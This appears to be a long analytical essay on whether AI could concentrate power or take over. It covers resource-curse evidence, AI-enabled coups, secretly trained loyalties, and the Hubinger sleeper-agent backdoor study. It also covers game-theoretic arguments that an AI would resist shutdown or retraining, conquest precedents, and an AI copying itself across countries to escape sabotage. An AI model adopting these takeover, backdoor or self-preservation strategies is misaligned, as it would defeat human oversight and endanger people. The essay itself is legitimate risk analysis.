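Drago and Laine's main evidence is the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and slower growth than others. A ruler who can sell oil depends less on productive citizens.

Their own examples show that resource income alone does not determine how well a ruler provides for the population. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to fear, arguing that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

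Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, but not for China.

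Other researchers doubt that there is a general resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Countries with weak governments may fail to develop other industries, which would make them look dependent on oil. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the curse does appear in the same data after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. Tomas Havranek and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies of how natural resources affect economic growth and found that about 40% reported a negative effect, 40% no effect and 20% a positive one.

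If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes when rulers control the money, so it would matter a good deal whether AI profits went to a government or to millions of shareholders. But evidence from oil states can't test the most worrying part of the argument, because every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that need, along with the threat of revolt that helped people in Oman. They also point out that AI won't run out, so rulers would have less reason to develop other sources of income.

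### Money and advice

Obscure rules are easier to buy than high office. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own fortune on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Raquel Alexander and colleagues (2009) estimated that companies that had lobbied for a temporary US tax break on foreign profits saved about $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. Few voters had an opinion on that tax break. A law letting one company's AI run the army would attract more attention, but a series of small exemptions from safety testing might not.

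The influence from lobbying goes first to the owners and executives who pay for it. An AI that planned a company's lobbying could push for something the company didn't want, but only if the company failed to notice.

Giving advice is a more direct way for an AI to gain influence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The politicians would still vote, but they would be choosing among options the AI had drawn up. This could give a lot of power to whoever trains the AI. The AI itself would gain power only if it had lasting aims and slanted its advice to serve them.

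Leaders can guard against slanted advice by asking several advisers, and ministers have long had to work with civil servants who know more than they do. But several copies of one model, or models with similar training, may all give advice with the same slant. A leader who stopped using AI might make worse decisions than rivals who kept using it.

### Armed forces that cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. Special forces officers refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

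Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could deploy military AI that obeys them personally, even when their orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a hidden allegiance into systems that the government later buys. If AI builds the next AI, the allegiance might pass from one generation to the next.
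- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

They add that the plotters might not need to control most of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stood aside.

Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. This behaviour is much simpler than a lasting allegiance that guides complicated plans, but it survived standard safety training, which shows that such training can miss deliberately hidden behaviour.

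The argument about open loyalty is stronger because the AI would only have to follow orders, which is what its buyers want. Generals and legislators would have good reasons to object, since a president with an army of such AI would no longer need them. They could insist that several authorities control the weapons, or that the weapons refuse unlawful commands. Whether they would do so in time depends on politics. In a country where one person already controls the army, there may be nobody who can demand these limits.

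An AI-enabled coup gives power to whoever the AI obeys, but it might also help an AI take power for itself. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A successful plotter would then rule only for as long as the AI obeyed. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand over power to the plotter, this would be evidence that its makers had aligned it.

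| Route | Who gains power first | What would give the power to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments stop needing citizens | Rulers and the owners of AI | They leave decisions to systems they can no longer check or replace |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Company owners and executives | The AI directs the spending towards its own aims, unnoticed |
| Advice | Whoever trains or instructs the adviser | The adviser has lasting aims, and leaders have no independent second opinion |
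| Automated armed forces | Whoever the weapons obey | The weapons stop obeying |

So in all four cases, an argument that AI would take power needs a premise about the AI's aims as well as one about wealth. The premise about aims is unnecessary if the argument is that a small group of people would take power.

### Barnett's case for trade over violence

Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI able to take over would probably do better by getting rich. It could buy what it wants, whereas a war would use up resources and the AI could lose everything if it were defeated. Humans who are easy to defeat are also no great threat, and there is little to gain from defeating them. He expects AIs to compromise and trade under laws descended from today's, with people keeping their property and the income from it even after AIs have become much more powerful. He does not rule out a violent takeover, and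 has put the chance of one in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the losses from war with an example. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect to end up with 40% of the original resources by fighting. Any deal that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

If the AI is far stronger, Barnett's argument is still a reason to expect peace, but the same arithmetic gives people less reason to expect a good life. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of resources. It can expect about 98% of resources from fighting, so it would have no reason to accept less in a deal, and people would get at most 2%. That might be plenty if the economy had grown fiftyfold, since 2% of it would equal everything the world produces today. But the amount of land would be the same, and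 farming already takes up about a third of it.

*AGI & War* disputes a related argument by the economist Garett Jones, who points out that powerful people today generally trade with the weak instead of robbing them. The post replies that people currently produce most of what is valuable, so killing them would destroy most of what an attacker might want. AI that did the work itself would lose much less by killing them.

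Wars also break out when both sides would have been better off with a deal, often because they misjudge each other's strength or because neither can trust the other to keep its word. In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI. It is hard to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works. An AI that grew stronger every month could also reopen any bargain later, which would give people a reason to strike while they still could.

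Barnett's argument assumes that the law will continue to bind the strongest party. Khodorkovsky's shares, contracts and excellent lawyers did little to protect him from the Russian state. Barnett would reply that AIs would check each other, but they could do so only if they did not act as one coalition.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein agree that trade can keep the peace, but they think present law prevents it. A company that finds its AI has somewhat different goals from its own will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can expect this, so it has a reason to resist, and the law gives it nothing to lose. They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

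| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| **People attack AI** | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Promising not to harm AIs might fix this in some cases but not others. In the model, such a promise is a gift to the AI. If people could take 5,000 by exploiting the AI, they might let it keep 1,500, which is more than it would get by fighting back. But if they could take only 3,999, a gift of 1,000 would leave them with 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the AI alone, and a smaller gift would not satisfy it. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

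Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might sell a vaccine formula in return for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off, so the value of keeping the peace grows. Suppose lasting trade raised each side's payoff from peace to 10,000 and left the other payoffs unchanged. A side would then do better by keeping the peace if it thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that the other would too. Mutual attack would still be possible, because a side that was sure of being attacked would attack as well.

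The proposal works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even after AI is better at everything. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since controlling a robot would use chips needed for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy would not have this reason to pay people, because they need energy too. The average American uses about 9,000 watts, counting all forms of energy, or 18 times as much as one of the robots in the previous section's example. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply "and let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that trade would not restrain a nearly all-powerful AI.

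Guive Assadi works with Barnett at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs with property would be afraid to rob people, because each AI might be the next victim. The other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth for a similar reason. This reason for peace might hold even if AIs no longer needed human labour. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi contrasts his argument with Salib and Goldstein's, which requires AIs to keep wanting to employ people.

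Fear of setting a precedent does restrain governments from seizing property, but they have often seized one group's property while protecting everyone else's. After the Yukos affair, most other Russian tycoons kept their companies by staying out of politics. The United States took land from Native Americans and enforced the titles of the settlers who received it. AIs could draw an equally clear line between themselves and people, and seize only people's property.

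The most obvious danger of AI rights is that an AI could own wealth and use it to buy computing power, influence or weapons, without having to deceive anyone about whose money it was spending. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and would deny them any right to broad privacy or to improve or copy themselves freely. They still think rights would reduce the risk more often than increase it. But an AI with money and the right to make contracts could rent servers in many countries, and a regulator would have to find out what it was running on them.

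## How often technological and economic leads have been decisive

An AI with money, servers and people working for it would still have to beat opponents who fought back. In the many past contests between unequal sides, several winners took control of a region, sometimes with a tiny force, but none took control of the whole world.

| Case | Size of the lead | Duration | Outcome | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
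| Cortés in Mexico | Steel, horses and cannons, but only about 500 men at first | 1519–1521 | Conquest of the Aztec empire | Local allies, smallpox |
| Pizarro in Peru | Similar weapons, with 168 men | 1532–1572 | Conquest of the Inca empire | Civil war, disease, local allies |
| Portugal in the Indian Ocean | Better ships and cannons, with about 1,000 soldiers | 1506–1513 | Control of key ports, but not of the empires inland | Local allies and rivalries |
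| Industrial Britain | About half the world's iron and coal output around 1860 | Roughly a century | Rule over about a quarter of the world's land at its peak | Naval power, local soldiers and taxes |
| US nuclear monopoly | The only atomic bombs | 1945–1949 | No conquest, and no Soviet retreat from eastern Europe | Few bombs, a large Soviet army, reluctance to start a war |
| US in Vietnam | Far more money and firepower | 1965–1973 | Collapse of its ally in 1975 | Soviet and Chinese aid to the North, opposition at home |
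| US in Afghanistan | Far more money and firepower | 2001–2021 | Quick overthrow of the Taliban, who returned to power in 2021 | Safe havens in Pakistan, a weak Afghan government |

The size of a lead by itself predicts little about whether it will be decisive. Cortés defeated the Aztecs, while the United States lost to the Taliban despite having a far greater advantage in wealth and weapons than he had.

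### The conquistadors as precedents

Kokotajlo uses the first three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that an AI could take over without godlike technology or more strength than the rest of the world combined. The Afonso of the title is Afonso de Albuquerque, who led the Portuguese campaign.

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In 1520 the people of the capital drove him out with heavy losses, but he returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local men with the same equipment could have done this. He credits both the Spaniards' weapons and the skill in strategy and diplomacy they had learned from earlier conquests.

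Matthew Barnett objected that disease mattered far more. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people already had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three long histories. He points out that disease didn't help the Portuguese. Barnett answered that the Portuguese mostly took trading ports, not whole civilisations. They also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left rival merchants a route through the Red Sea.

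The timing in Mexico partly supports each of them. Smallpox reached the region in 1520, after Cortés had seized the emperor, so smallpox played no part in his first success. But that success was temporary, and his lasting victory came after the epidemic.

Historians also stress local allies. According to a Publishers Weekly review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall calls the conquest in many respects a civil war between native peoples, because the Spaniards' allies vastly outnumbered them. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that in Asia and Africa, Europeans expanded before the industrial revolution by winning local support and deferring to states that were too strong to fight. One reviewer of his later book thinks he goes too far, since naval and financial strength helped Britain defeat Mysore, in southern India, in the 1790s.

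If allies did most of the fighting, the conquests are precedents for winning by recruiting allies at least as much as for winning by better technology. Kokotajlo accepts this. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", in which each victory brings new allies for the next. He suggests that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge.

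Anyone who cites Cortés must also assume that AI can act through people on a large scale. His allies joined him because they resented Aztec rule. An AI's recruits would have to resent their own governments more than they feared the AI, or not know that they were helping it.

### How long a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how far ahead a project would need to be. He was answering people who expected AI to develop as the industrial revolution did, with gradual progress across many firms and countries, but 10 to 100 times faster. They thought rivals would always be too close behind for any one project to take over. His argument had three steps:

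1. Since the industrial revolution, a 30-year lead over everyone else would have been enough to conquer the world. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a project could keep one by hoarding its discoveries while still using everyone else's.

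He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the third step was mistaken because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a rival discovers 30 ideas a year and the leader is 90 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the rival discovers 300 ideas a year and can cover the same gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need to be 900 ideas ahead.

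He compares two projects that share nothing to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time gap shrinks dramatically.

The mistake overturned his main argument, but his conclusion could still be true. He still thinks that shorter leads would be enough in a faster world, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably get far enough ahead. Whether a lead is enough therefore depends a good deal on how much of the progress the leader makes in secret. The calculation in which a three-month lead grew to between six and nine doublings of software assumed that nothing leaked.

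One reader disputed the first step, arguing that if all of 1939 Germany had moved to 1910, it would have kept its army and factories but lost its foreign suppliers. It had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish conquering western Europe, and the Europe of 1910 couldn't have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have seized what it needed or reorganised its economy within a year or two, but conceded that the reader might be right. An AI that depended on chips from factories its opponents controlled would have the same problem.

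The reader also pointed out that the United States had about a 30-year lead in Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons there dated from the war with the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989. With that lead, the United States could overthrow a government in weeks but could not keep another one in power.

### Two base rates from the same seven cases

The *rule of succession* estimates a probability from a short record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that, before the first trial, every possible success rate was equally likely.

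None of the seven leads in the table gave its holder control of the world. If success means controlling the world, the next lead has a 1/9 chance of success, or about 11%. If success means lasting control of a region, or of the ports that one side wanted, then Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese and the British all succeeded, and the chance is 5/9, or about 56%.

| How the cases are counted | Whole world | Region |
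|---|---|---|
| All seven cases | 0 of 7, so 11% | 4 of 7, so 56% |
| With eight failed expeditions added | 0 of 15, so 6% | 4 of 15, so 29% |
| With similar cases merged | 0 of 4, so 17% | 2 of 4, so 50% |

The second row allows for selection, since people remember Cortés because he won. Kokotajlo guesses that between six and twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. The Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's later book, *Empires of the Weak*, adds that Portugal and the Habsburgs spent huge sums in North Africa and gained little, and that the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698. Nobody has a full list of failures, so the number eight is only an illustration, but it is enough to halve the chance of winning a region.

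The third row counts related cases as one. Pizarro probably copied Cortés, and all three early conquerors came from neighbouring kingdoms within about 30 years of each other. Counting them as one case, and the two American wars as another, leaves four cases. The estimate for the whole world then rises from 11% to 17%, even though the evidence is no more favourable to conquest, because with so few cases the estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption.

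The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. The list includes the nuclear monopoly, although the United States never tried to conquer anyone with it. Someone who counted every leading power of the past few centuries might find 50 that failed to take over the world, and arrive at an estimate of about 2%.

These figures are far too unstable to use as the probability that a lead in AI would be decisive. But the cases do show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large state and that a great advantage does not always bring victory.

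### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A lead in AI might differ from earlier leads by growing instead of fading. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country could dominate economically without attacking anyone. It assumes that AI and robots can do all kinds of work, so that output can pay for more labour, which produces more output. Each economy then follows this equation:

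Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. Growth gets faster over time, and a larger economy speeds up sooner. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the others, trading with each other, have 40%. When the leader has grown tenfold, the others have grown only two and a half times, so the leader has 86% of world output. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

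A country has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest of the world would pull ahead instead. The United States has about a quarter. But Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives roughly that figure.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

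Forethought finds the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology fairly convincing. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. German workers might, for example, use American AI to learn how to make robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To outgrow the world, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales, guard its secrets and accept lower growth for a while. Forethought thinks a group that had seized power, or an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, might do this.

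A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AI does the research, because no human researchers will be left to leak them. That may be right about spies, but a rival who stole the model would also have the AI that does the research, and would then mainly need chips to run it.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive machinery and buildings. A company that started with $1 trillion of these and doubled it every month would pass the world's total in nine months, perhaps before a competitor caught up. If doubling took about a year, which Forethought thinks more likely soon after AI can do all human work, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

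The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first matters so much. He argues that nations rise by adopting general-purpose technologies across many sectors, not by dominating a few leading industries (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands more through the gradual spread of iron machinery than through its famous cotton mills. In an interview republished as *China vs. USA* (2026), he describes the contest over AI as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. He uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through one country's own economy, whereas Forethought's objection concerns its spread to other countries.

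If he is right, a country could build the best AI and still fall behind one that used AI better. But his evidence comes from technologies that people had to learn to use, and AI that could install itself and train the staff might spread much faster. He is also writing about economic leadership, which industrial Britain had without being able to conquer France or Germany.

US policy shows how hard it would be to hold on to a lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution, which made some nations much richer than others. It says the administration wants American dominance, partly through technology exports. Exports bring in money and influence, but by Forethought's reasoning they would also help other countries keep up.

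### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country with 90% of the world's output would still have reason to fear a rival that could destroy its cities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it both undermined nuclear deterrence and produced an extremely rapid leap in military ability, since rivals could match gradual progress.

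Deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. To prevent one, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos almost at once, and shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that expense is the main obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, a rival can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, the defender would have the cost advantage instead.

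Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A leading country could then afford huge fleets of radar satellites to spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Better accuracy would allow smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against striking first.

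Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At two rocket companies, research and administration account for between half and about 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes materials and manual work. Pimpale replies that components could also become much cheaper. For example, a device that helps determine a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

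A first strike would also have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. If interceptors stop 90% of the remaining 30, three still get through on average. The interceptors would need a success rate of almost 98% to have even a 50% chance of stopping all 30. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent.

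The defender could also use AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may help more with deception than with detection, as a "fog of war machine" that keeps weapons hidden. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think AI's power to bring total dominance will stay limited as long as states can retaliate, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with them.

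These objections make a disarming strike look unlikely in the near future, but they are weaker against a very large lead. A defender's decoys and new submarines also cost money, and an opponent with far better AI might find a weakness that neither side had thought of. Fear of such a strike could be dangerous even if nobody could carry one out. Horowitz (2026) expects that states will be more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed if they doubt their ability to retaliate.

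### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals may act before they find out whether their weapons still work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state a monopoly on power, a situation they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks on training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They think this threat already exists and that governments should make the situation more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities.

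This thinking has precedents. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead:

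- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
- If so, it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- If it does, the United States will back down and not risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The second premise may be the hardest to judge, because no single training run marks when an AI project becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing the technology, and so would not need to attack. Delaney replies that attacks could start small, which would show where China's limits are.

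Slow progress gives rivals time to notice a lead and to catch up. A sudden jump might leave them no time for either, which would make a decisive lead more likely and timely sabotage less likely.

### An AI's lead over everyone

Most of this research concerns one state's lead over another, and its conclusions don't transfer easily to an AI that is fighting all of humanity. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose. An AI might not care about cities, and its data centres could be inside the country that wanted to destroy it. Even if the AI still depended on people and power stations, a government that bombed them would be bombing its own citizens.

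Sabotage also works best against a project in a known place. Once an AI had copied itself to servers in many countries, a strike on its original data centre would achieve little.

American defeats may also be poor evidence about such an AI because it might lack the moral scruples that restrain states. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, uses Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to argue that even a huge advantage may not let a state impose its will at an acceptable moral cost. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have violently resisted outsiders. Modern states could easily kill them all but choose not to. An AI without such scruples would have more options than the United States had in Vietnam, but as long as it needed people's labour, it would face strikes and guerrillas as occupying armies do.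 Mateusz says someone can doubt that AI will let a state dominate its rivals and still think that an AI might take over or badly destabilise civilisation.

The two kinds of lead can also combine. Kokotajlo says that when he imagines a company taking over the US government, he usually imagines AI has already taken over the company. An AI that controlled the leading state from within would have that state's army, economy and nuclear weapons without having to defeat them.
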